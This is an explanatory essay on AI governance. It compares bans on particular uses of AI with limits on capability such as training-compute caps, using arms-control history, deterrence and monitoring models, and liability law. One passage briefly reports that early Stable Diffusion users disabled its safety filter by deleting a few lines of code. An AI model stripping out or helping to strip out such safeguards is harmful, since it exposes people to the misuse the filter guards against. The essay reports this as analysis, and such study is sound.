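# Bans on particular uses versus limits on capability in AI safety agreements

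## What is the difference between banning a use and restraining a capability?

Governments and companies that want to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence can agree on two kinds of rule. A *use ban* forbids doing a particular thing with a technology but leaves the technology itself lawful. A *capability restraint* limits what anyone may research, build, possess or transfer, regardless of the intended use. States have long used both in arms control, promising not to use certain weapons and not to make or hold others. By late 2026, there were rules or serious proposals of each kind for AI.

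One use ban came out of a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 between US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under that rule, either country may train the most powerful military AI it can, buy chips for it, connect it to its armed forces and even have it plan an attack, but may not let it launch a major attack alone.

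*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, contains a draft treaty that restrains capability. The treaty would prohibit training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, whatever the model's purpose. A model meant for translating novels would fall under the cap along with one meant for cyberattacks, unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception. Small training runs would stay free of oversight, and people could keep using existing models, so a general who used one to run a military strike would not breach the cap.

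### The technology in outline

Most of this debate concerns *general-purpose AI*, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. This includes chatbots but not self-driving cars.

The core of such a system is a model, a neural network made up of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its *weight*, and a leading model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers train the model by running examples through it and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, divides training into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training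 refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can then run the model, which engineers call inference. Inference needs far less computation than training.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At full speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand H100s about 12 days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Scher and colleagues' figures, so their treaty would have forbidden it.

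A *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, can give developers extra duties and still let them keep building. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as a frontier model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

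Because pre-training draws on such varied material, one set of weights can summarise a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Companies then build products around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other tools. A different firm can use a model from the same developer for its customer-service desk. One training run therefore serves thousands of uses, which makes regulation difficult. Schwab and colleagues point out that training establishes the dangerous abilities and every product built on the model inherits them, but no single product reveals them all. An inspector could approve a bank's chatbot without learning that the underlying model can help someone break into the bank.

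Developers and outside testers look for such abilities with *capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) urged developers to run these evaluations before release, but warned that they would miss things because nobody can foresee every use of a general model. Restraining capability directly is also difficult because a model can't be evaluated until it exists. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to cap what models can do, but settled on capping compute as a proxy because no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

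### Where a rule can apply

The stage at which a rule applies is its *control point*. For AI, the stages are, in rough order, inputs (such as chips), research, training, possession of the finished model, its transfer to others, release, deployment and use.

Rules exist, or have been drafted, for most of these stages. The US government restricts inputs by letting China buy Nvidia's H200 chip only under licence. The draft treaty would restrict both training and research into training algorithms, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. A rule on possession might require whoever holds a powerful model's weights to guard them against theft, and a rule on transfer might forbid sending them abroad.

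Release means giving other people access to the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights and let customers send queries, which allows the developer to filter requests and cut off abusers. Anderljung and Hazell noted that early users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. The next stage, deployment, means putting a finished system to work, either inside the company that built it or for customers. The last stage is what somebody does with the system.

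Rules on inputs, research, training, possession and transfer are normally capability restraints, and rules on the final act are use bans. Rules on release and deployment fall in between, so it helps to ask whether they depend on what the model is used for. "Do not deploy this model to rank job applicants" is a use ban. "Do not deploy any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent" works as a capability restraint because it bars every use of the model, including harmless ones.

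Agreements on older weapons also apply at different stages. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements on the research, development, production, deployment or use of weapons. Among their examples, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to deny access to the technology behind the bomb. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid making and stockpiling the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. New START limited how many nuclear weapons the US and Russia could each have.

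*International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) narrows the possible targets of binding international AI rules to three: downstream uses, upstream development and industrial inputs.

Rules on downstream uses would control or forbid the most harmful applications of AI, as the EU's AI Act does with social scoring. They are attractive because they are simple. States name the harm they fear and can add to the list later if they agree. Baker argues that a use ban addresses people who mean to do harm but does little about accidents, in which a system malfunctions or slips out of its developers' control while doing a job that everyone considered acceptable. States could keep AI out of power grids or nuclear command systems altogether, but that would help only in those areas.

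Rules on development apply to the technology itself. States might have to warn one another before a large training run, obtain approval for it, test the resulting model against agreed safety measures, or protect its weights from theft. Such rules can address accidents as well as misuse. They also need a threshold, because small systems pose little danger, and somebody has to keep revising that threshold as the technology changes.

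Rules on industrial inputs apply one step earlier, in the supply chain. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because officials can count them, track them and withhold them from a buyer, and because the supply chain for the best ones is unusually concentrated. Chip controls can also help enforce the other kinds of rule, so a use ban and a capability restraint are not always alternatives. Members of an agreement could, for instance, deny chips to a state that had broken its promises about use.

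A year earlier, Anderljung and Hazell had started from the person doing harm. They describe a Misuse Chain in which someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the misuse does damage, and society responds. Intervening at the first step can prevent the damage altogether, but it also takes the capability away from people with good purposes and may reduce use more than misuse, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They concluded that restricting a capability makes sense when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to do it. They class content filters and checks on customers as restrictions on capabilities. One product can combine restrictions on use and capability, as when a company forbids a use in its terms of service and also trains the model to be bad at it.

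Lawmakers outside the United States and China have so far focused more on prohibiting uses than capabilities. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, bills, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions, leaving out military AI, and found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Ninety address a use and 24 a capability, meaning what a system can do. The remaining 13 forbid a specified harmful outcome, regardless of anyone's design or intent. This imbalance affects when officials can act, because they can test for a capability before release but can enforce a rule on use only after somebody has broken it.

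### Absolute and conditional rules

Both use bans and capability restraints can be absolute or conditional. An *absolute rule*, such as "no gas", applies in all circumstances. A *conditional rule*, such as "no incendiary weapons near civilians", permits an act in some contexts and forbids it in others. People often confuse a rule's strictness with the stage at which it applies, which makes it easy to assume that use bans are flexible and capability restraints are strict.

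| | Absolute | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban | No handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI; no use of lasers designed to blind | Most EU prohibitions on AI practices |
| Capability restraint | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with approval (draft treaty); H200 chips for China only under licence |

The nuclear rule comes from a November 2024 meeting where Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It covers only one decision about one class of weapon, but it allows no exceptions. The international protocol on blinding lasers is also narrow and absolute. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and it forbids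 any use of them. (It also forbids transferring them, so it is not purely a use ban.) The chip rule, by contrast, applies whatever a Chinese buyer might want the H200 for, but a licence lifts it.

The boundary between the table's columns is not firm, because a drafter can restate any conditional rule as an absolute ban on a narrower act, such as "never use incendiary weapons near civilians". A workable test is to call a rule conditional if the person applying it has to weigh the circumstances, such as how near civilians are. The Trump–Xi rule is close to absolute by this test, but someone still has to judge what counts as "major". Bessent also described the understanding more broadly, as human involvement in any military decision that AI makes. The training cap is not quite absolute either, because the treaty's technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles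 and medical technology, subject to a US or Chinese veto.

In Lamberth and Scharre's reading of the historical record, states at war have generally complied better with complete bans on weapons than with rules that permit their use in some circumstances.

### Promises, checks and penalties

Any rule in the table could be set by a treaty, which binds the states that join it; by a political understanding between leaders, which has no legal force; or by a company's public promise. Both of the US–China rules rest on political understandings. AI developers publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with their models and consist largely of use bans. Several also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. These frameworks are closer to conditional capability restraints.

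Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter less than one might expect. Lamberth and Scharre point to binding treaties that states broke in wartime and to informal arrangements that worked, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of certain missiles. AI adds a complication because private companies build the most powerful models, and treaties seldom place duties on companies directly. Baker notes that states would normally have to pass domestic laws to apply a treaty's limits to these companies.

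*Compliance* means that a party does what it promised, *verification* is how another party checks, and *enforcement* is anything done to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Discussions of AI agreements mix up the three, though each can exist without the others. For example, the United States and China may both be complying with the nuclear understanding without either being able to show it. Lamberth and Scharre judge that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, nine days after the meeting, that neither side had explained how the newer understanding on military operations would work.

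Checking can also happen where nobody has the power to act on the result. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models and publishes findings, but it cannot compel a developer to change a model, according to Schwab and colleagues. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, inspectors and chip tracking would verify compliance, while enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting another country's AI project. Scher and colleagues separate verification from enforcement because tracking chips may expose a secret training run but cannot stop a government that openly decides to start one.

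## How does the form of a rule affect whether it can be enforced?

No court can compel a great power to keep an arms agreement, so an agreement lasts only while each party would rather keep it than break it. The form of the rule affects that choice, partly because it affects whether rivals understand the limit the same way.

### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Armies at war can rarely negotiate how they will fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that they can still settle on limits through tacit bargaining, in which each side guesses what the other expects and acts on that. The guesses match only if one answer stands out. For example, two people who must divide $100 without speaking can both settle on $50 because no other split is as obvious.

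Schelling's main example was poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe during the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. Both sides could understand "no gas" without guessing, whereas "some gas" would have left open how much, where and in what circumstances. Several limited rules might have made sense, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some might have been fairer to both sides than a total ban. But neither side could have known which of these rules the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended any chance of restraint.

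Schelling concluded that limits reached without full negotiation have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Korean War, the United States used no atomic weapons at all. A limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to keep, because no particular size is more obvious than another. Similarly, a country that sends an ally equipment but no soldiers sets a clear limit, but if it sends even a few soldiers, others can't tell how many will follow.

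Schelling also proposed a thought experiment in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize if they all write the same thing. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match one another, while people who chose anything more elaborate would match few others or none. He conceded that this would not prove which limits could survive a war.

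A clear limit also partly enforces itself. If one side breaks it, the two sides may not find another limit before the fighting spreads, so both have a reason to avoid the first violation. Such limits are fragile for the same reason. Schelling thought the main inhibition against using nuclear weapons in a limited war might disappear the first time someone used one.

Conditional rules are harder to enforce because violations are less clear. If an army may use incendiary weapons away from civilians, it can move its strikes gradually closer to a village. Each strike looks like a debatable judgement, so the other side never has an obvious moment to respond.

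But Schelling's argument supports rules that are easy to recognise, which need not be absolute. American aircraft bombed North Korea but stayed out of China. That limit depended on location, and it held because the Yalu River marked the border where everyone could see it.

The argument is also weaker where rivals have time to talk. In his later book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling wrote that tacit bargaining leaves "little room for fine print". With enough time and enough lawyers, he added, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. The Geneva conventions were detailed enough to specify how to mark a hospital roof, and enemies in the Second World War kept to them to a remarkable extent. Schelling thought they did so mainly because each side wanted the same treatment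 in return. Lamberth and Scharre make a similar exception for the complicated US–Soviet missile treaties, which involved only two parties and applied in peacetime.

Some AI rules would pass Schelling's test more easily than others. "No AI decides to launch a nuclear weapon" is about as simple as "no gas". The Trump–Xi rule on major military operations is less simple, because both "major" and human involvement are matters of degree. An absolute capability restraint can have the same weakness. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is one point on a smooth scale, and a government that wanted to train at twice that level could ask why the line wasn't there instead. A written treaty can fix the number, but rivals would be unlikely to converge on it by themselves in a crisis. Lamberth and Scharre note that even "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI.

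### What monitoring gives away

Rivals who agree on a limit still want to know whether the other side is keeping it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the inspections needed to check this can prevent agreement, because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They use this problem to explain why rivals pass up large savings. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals who each cut their forces equally could have saved much of their share without changing the balance between them. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

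In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. The first state will keep a deal if the following holds (this version leaves out a small adjustment for delay):

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × reward ≥ λ × advantage − cost

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded. The reward is what the state gets for keeping the deal, which it loses if the programme is discovered. The advantage is what the state would gain from new weapons, compared with getting caught, and the cost is what it spends on building them. Better monitoring raises the left-hand side. A weapon that is quicker to build or more valuable raises the temptation on the right-hand side, so inspectors need to see more.

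This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because beyond some point the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum.

Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. It would be no worse off for having signed, and until then both states would have saved the cost of an arms race.

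Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Proving the suspension would have meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had been in charge of hiding the programmes. The same office ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites, and senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, they would have satisfied Washington and there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to test, since Washington might have wanted Saddam gone anyway, but captured recordings of his meetings show him and his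 officials worrying about what inspectors would learn.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without using inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, because countries could quickly call up conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military work. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how little ammunition and equipment it had.

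In a later case, enforcement depended on how the inspections were designed. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower checks. American inspectors monitored one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

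Coe and Vaynman also suggest having a third party do the monitoring and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else it learned secret.

Dual-use technology makes the trade-off harder to manage. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and each inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and outsiders cannot tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are few and mostly separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, so inspectors there learn little about its tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why many states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Shipyards, by contrast, are full of naval secrets, but inspectors did not need to enter them because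 battleships are easy to tell apart from freighters.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the US Space Shuttle, and American negotiators struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Closer inspection would also have exposed satellites that both countries' forces had come to rely on. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

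AI models look more like spacecraft than uranium plants, because one set of weights serves so many purposes that an inspector checking for a forbidden one might learn a great deal else. A use ban can avoid this problem because other states watch what a country does rather than inspect what it owns. However, they may discover a violation only after the damage is done, and the use must be visible to them. Soldiers can tell when someone has attacked them with gas, but nobody outside a command centre can see whether a human or a machine ordered a strike. Checking a ban on AI-launched strikes could therefore require access to some of a country's most secret systems, while counting the chips in a data centre might require much less access.

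### When a penalty is enough

A rule may fail to deter violations even when everyone can see them. A small model with invented numbers shows why the timing of detection matters. Suppose a party gains G by cheating, is caught with probability p, and faces a penalty S if caught. Assume that it cheats whenever it expects a net gain.

Suppose that others detect the cheating only after the cheat has gained from it, as when an army lets an AI launch a surprise attack and the victim finds out afterwards. If G is the gain, p the chance of detection and S the penalty, the cheat can expect G − pS, so the penalty deters it only if pS is greater than G. With G = 10 and S = 5, no detection rate is high enough, because even a cheat that is certain to be caught comes out 5 ahead.

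If others detect the cheating early enough to stop it, a cheat who is caught gains nothing and still suffers the penalty. The cheat's expected payoff is then (1 − p)G − pS, so the penalty deters cheating if pS is greater than (1 − p)G. With the same gain and penalty as before, p must be above two thirds.

The penalty for cheating is often small because punishment also hurts the state that imposes it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this is true of every response, from sanctions to war. Early detection helps deter cheating because the cheater stands to lose what it would have gained, in addition to being punished.

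A larger penalty makes early detection less important. If the penalty S rises to 20, late detection is enough whenever p is above one half. Gas in the Second World War roughly fits this pattern, because an attack would have been obvious and the other side could have retaliated with gas of its own.

Violations of use bans are usually detected late and violations of capability restraints early, but not always. A regulator might find an unlawful hiring tool in its first week and have it switched off before the employer gains much, while inspectors might discover a secret training run only after the model is finished. The chance of detection can also differ. A ban on an obvious act, backed by a penalty of 20, would deter better than a cap on training whose monitors catch only three secret runs in ten. Even if the monitors stopped every run they caught, they would need to catch more than a third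 to deter violations.

### Breakout

Between these cases lies a range in which others notice the violation but can stop only part of it. Arms controllers worry about *breakout*, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability or use before others can respond. To add it to the model, let f be the share of the gain that a response can still stop. A cheat who is caught keeps (1 − f)G and pays S, so deterrence requires p to be greater than G/(fG + S). With G still at 10, the detection rates needed are:

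| Share of the gain that a response stops | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Above 50% |
| Half | Impossible | Above 40% |
| Four fifths | Above 77% | Above 36% |
| All | Above 67% | Above 33% |

With the smaller penalty, a response has to stop more than half the gain before any amount of monitoring can help.

A ban on a particular use lets a government keep the means to violate it. If a government has trained a powerful model and connected it to its forces, it can break a promise not to let the model launch attacks as fast as someone can change the settings, which leaves others little time to respond. Under a limit on capability, a government that decides to cheat must build the forbidden thing before it can gain from cheating. That took years for battleships. For leading AI models, it may take the weeks or months of a training run, provided that the government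 does not already have the weights. The delay would be shorter for a government with a large stock of chips, and it would shrink further as training methods improved during a pause.

A limit on capability does not make breakout impossible, because people keep their knowledge. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 but kept the scientists who could have restarted them, which is one reason Coe and Vaynman rate Iraq's temptation to cheat as high.

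Deep restraints can also make breakout more rewarding. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret bombs matter much less when both sides already have a hundred than when neither has any. Similarly, a single secret, highly capable AI model would presumably be worth more if every other country had given up its most capable models.

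An advantage of use bans is that they leave every party able to retaliate in kind, though also able to break the rule. Schelling wrote that the understanding against using gas was enforceable only by the threat of using gas in return, and a country that had destroyed its own stocks could not have made that threat. The threat is less effective against a first strike that would disable the victim. It cannot prevent accidents, and it does little to deter a criminal group with no comparable assets to lose.

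### Penalties after harm and rules before it

Governments face a similar choice in domestic law between holding people liable for harm they cause and regulating their conduct beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) argued that the choice should depend on four things: whether the authorities or the people involved know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each method costs to run.

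*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes between preventing an act, penalising the act and penalising the harm it causes. In one of its examples, someone stands to gain 50 from an act that has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. A penalty that applies only if the harm occurs will deter this person only if they have at least 500 to lose, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A penalty for the act itself will deter anyone with at least 50 to lose.

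Shavell suggests that governments inspect nuclear plants, food factories and cinemas, instead of waiting to sue them, because a bad enough accident would cost more than the owner could pay. Likewise, if an AI company released a model that helped someone start an epidemic, the damage would far exceed any fine the company could pay. For harms of that size, this argument supports rules that apply before release.

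Shavell argues that if the authorities cannot tell which of the people carrying guns will threaten someone, it may be best to let people carry them and punish those who brandish them. A ban on carrying guns would stop the few dangerous people but also restrict everyone else. A cap on training has the same drawback, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The case for restricting something before anyone misuses it is stronger when a regulator knows of a danger that users do not.

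Either approach can be cheaper. A fence around a reservoir costs less than police patrols looking for polluters, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive. Safety inspectors tend to check fixed equipment, such as sprinklers, rather than behaviour that changes from day to day, such as whether someone is using a barbecue safely. Withholding chips from a buyer is like putting up a fence. Monitoring what millions of people ask a chatbot is closer to putting an officer in every car, although software makes the monitoring much cheaper.

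The two kinds of AI rule do not fit exactly into Shavell's categories. A use ban penalises an act, and officials can enforce it before anyone is harmed if they discover the act in time. A cap on training also works by threatening a penalty, unless someone can physically withhold the chips. Shavell also assumes a state with power over the people it regulates, so his analysis applies more directly to AI companies than to governments, which can leave an agreement or refuse to pay penalties.

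A government can also use liability and regulation together. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that this is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little to set perfect rules, and people who cause harm sometimes avoid paying for it, so each method makes up for some of the other's failures.

### Who would sign

Limiting a capability early denies every party the technology's benefits and often requires more intrusive monitoring. Governments consider these drawbacks before deciding whether to join an agreement. If the important countries stay out, the agreement is of little use, even if it would deter every member from cheating.

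Let D be what it would be worth to a state for all the others to refrain completely, counting only restraint that depends on its joining. Let c be the share of that restraint which the rule delivers in practice, L the benefits that the state gives up and M the harm from what monitors learn. The state joins if

cD > L + M

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a use ban is cheap but leaky, with c = 0.3, L = 1 and M = 1. A capability restraint is expensive but much more reliable, with c = 0.9, L = 8 and M = 3. Whether a state would join, and which rule it would prefer, then depends on how much it fears what the others might do:

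| Value of full restraint by others (D) | Net gain from the use ban | Net gain from the capability restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 |

At 12, a state would sign the use ban but refuse the capability restraint, even though it provides three times as much restraint. Above 15, the state would prefer the capability restraint. On these numbers, use bans suit moderate dangers, and capability restraints suit dangers grave enough to justify giving up something valuable.

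One state's refusal to join can lead others to refuse. Suppose D is 20 and one state, which has a large AI industry, would give up benefits worth 16 by joining. Its costs would total 19 and its gain only 18, so it would stay out. If its absence reduces D for the remaining states from 20 to 12, they no longer have a reason to join either, and the agreement collapses.

The result depends heavily on c, the fraction of the promised restraint that is achieved. If training runs are easy to hide and c is only 0.6, the capability restraint's net gain at D = 20 falls from 7 to 1, and the use ban becomes the better option.

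Drafters can also reduce L by restraining less of the technology. If the restraint covered only the most dangerous part and L fell from 8 to 4, the state with D = 12 would gain 3.8 by joining, more than twice what it would gain from the use ban. The draft superintelligence treaty narrows its restraint in this way by exempting small training runs and existing models.

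## Which kinds of arms control have states kept?

Rulers have tried to restrain weapons since ancient times, so there is a long record to compare with these models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list 44 attempts, from Indian laws against poisoned arrows more than two thousand years ago to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even without a signed agreement.

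### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it. States decide whether they want one by weighing a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of starting an arms race. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but nearly all states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear arsenals, which are uniquely effective.

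States give up a weapon most readily when it adds to suffering without adding much to their strength. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect, such as glass. These fragments make wounds harder to treat but are no better at stopping a soldier than detectable ones. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing Germans they caught with one.

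Custom also affects which agreements states keep, and it isn't always logical. Armies have mostly kept to an 1899 ban on bullets that expand inside the body. Police forces use the same bullets because they are better at stopping an attacker and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander.

States may be unable to keep a limit even if they all want it. Scharre and Lamberth think a limit is most likely to last when it is clear, states are able to comply with it, they can see whether others are complying, and few countries need to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their first missile agreements using their own satellites rather than inspectors. The ability to comply also matters because governments have imperfect control over their own forces, and a rule is unlikely to last if obeying it gets their sailors killed.

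### The record by type of rule

Scharre and Lamberth's table gives each attempt a type and an outcome. Sorted by type, the results as of 2022 were:

| Type of rule | Entries | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | 16 | 7 successful or largely so; 3 failed; 3 unknown; 3 short-lived, overtaken by technology or mixed |
| Conditional rule on use | 3 | 2 failed; 1 mixed |
| Ban on development, production, stockpiling and use | 4 | All generally successful, with some exceptions |
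| Limit on quantity | 3 | 1 successful; 1 short-lived; 1 collapsed |
| Ban, limit or unwritten norm on deployment | 7 | 6 successful; 1 collapsed after the Cold War |
| Limit on the spread of weapons | 4 | 2 generally successful; 2 partly successful |
| Other | 7 | 4 successful or generally so; 1 short-lived; 1 collapsed; 1 never ratified |

These results do not favour use bans over capability restraints, or the reverse. Thirteen of the use bans have a known outcome, and seven of those succeeded. Setting aside rules on deployment, another 13 agreements limited only what people could develop, test, make, own or pass on, and seven of those succeeded as well. (Neither figure includes partial successes.)

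The four agreements that ban both having and using a weapon did better. They cover biological weapons, chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Because all four contain both bans, it is impossible to tell from the table which one mattered more.

States complied least with conditional rules on use. They kept all the bans on deployment, but those bans covered Antarctica, the seabed, space and the moon, where placing weapons offered little military advantage.

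Bans on use and limits on capability have also tended to end differently. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles and the 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities failed when armies broke them in war. Limits on capability more often ended in peacetime, when a government withdrew or let a treaty expire. Japan let the naval treaties expire in 1936, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it was worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not cover. Leaving openly gives other countries some warning, but a state can also cheat while a treaty is in force. Russia had tested missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 2012, seven years before the treaty ended.

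### Why rules with exceptions gave way

When the First World War began, the law of the sea allowed a warship to sink an enemy warship without warning. But before sinking a merchant ship, the attacker had to warn it, give it a chance to surrender and make sure its crew was safe.

Submarines could hardly follow these rules. They depended on staying hidden, were easy to ram or shell on the surface, and had no room for a captured crew. German submarine commanders mostly obeyed them at first anyway. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it instructed their captains to fire on any submarine obviously pursuing them with hostile intent. It assured the United States that these ships would never fire first. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning now risked the lives of everyone aboard.

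In February 1915, Germany responded to a British blockade by declaring that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. That May, a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. After American protests, Germany restrained its submarines on and off until January 1917, when it abandoned the limits altogether.

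Governments reaffirmed the same rules in 1930 and 1936. When the Second World War began, Germany again ordered its submarines to comply, then loosened the order within weeks. By then, even an unarmed merchant ship could radio a submarine's position to British warships. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, without first trying to comply.

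At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed banning submarines entirely. France and other countries refused, arguing that the problem was how navies used submarines, not the submarines themselves. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a total ban might have worked better, although the countries that valued submarines would still have had to accept it.

The rules on bombing cities failed for another reason. When Germany attacked Poland in 1939, it claimed that bombing Warsaw was legal because the 1907 rule protected only undefended cities and Warsaw had defences. Poland could do little to retaliate. Germany was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. Both governments had accepted President Franklin Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians, and Hitler ordered his air force not to provoke an air war with Britain.

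Britain and Germany's restraint in bombing weakened in stages. Britain at first attacked only ships, but after Germany bombed Rotterdam, it began to bomb railways, oil plants and factories in German cities too. Bombing was so inaccurate that a raid on a factory could look much like a raid on the city around it. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides stopped holding back.

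Scharre and Lamberth use this case to argue that the clarity of a rule matters apart from the value of the weapon. Both governments wanted to avoid attacks on cities, and Scharre and Lamberth see no evidence that either expected such attacks to win the war quickly. Yet both destroyed the other's cities and did not use gas. Leaders could keep gas in central stores, whereas bomber crews had to find their targets in the dark. The comparison is imperfect because some commanders valued bombing highly. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's air force after the First World War, had claimed that its effect on morale was twenty times its material effect.

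Two later rules tried to keep particular weapons away from civilians. A protocol to the 1980 convention allowed armies to lay mines near a town only if an enemy military objective was close by or if they marked the minefield. Many armies ignored the rule, and some deliberately used mines to hurt civilians. Mines remain dangerous after a war ends, so the harm accumulated. By the mid-1990s, there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

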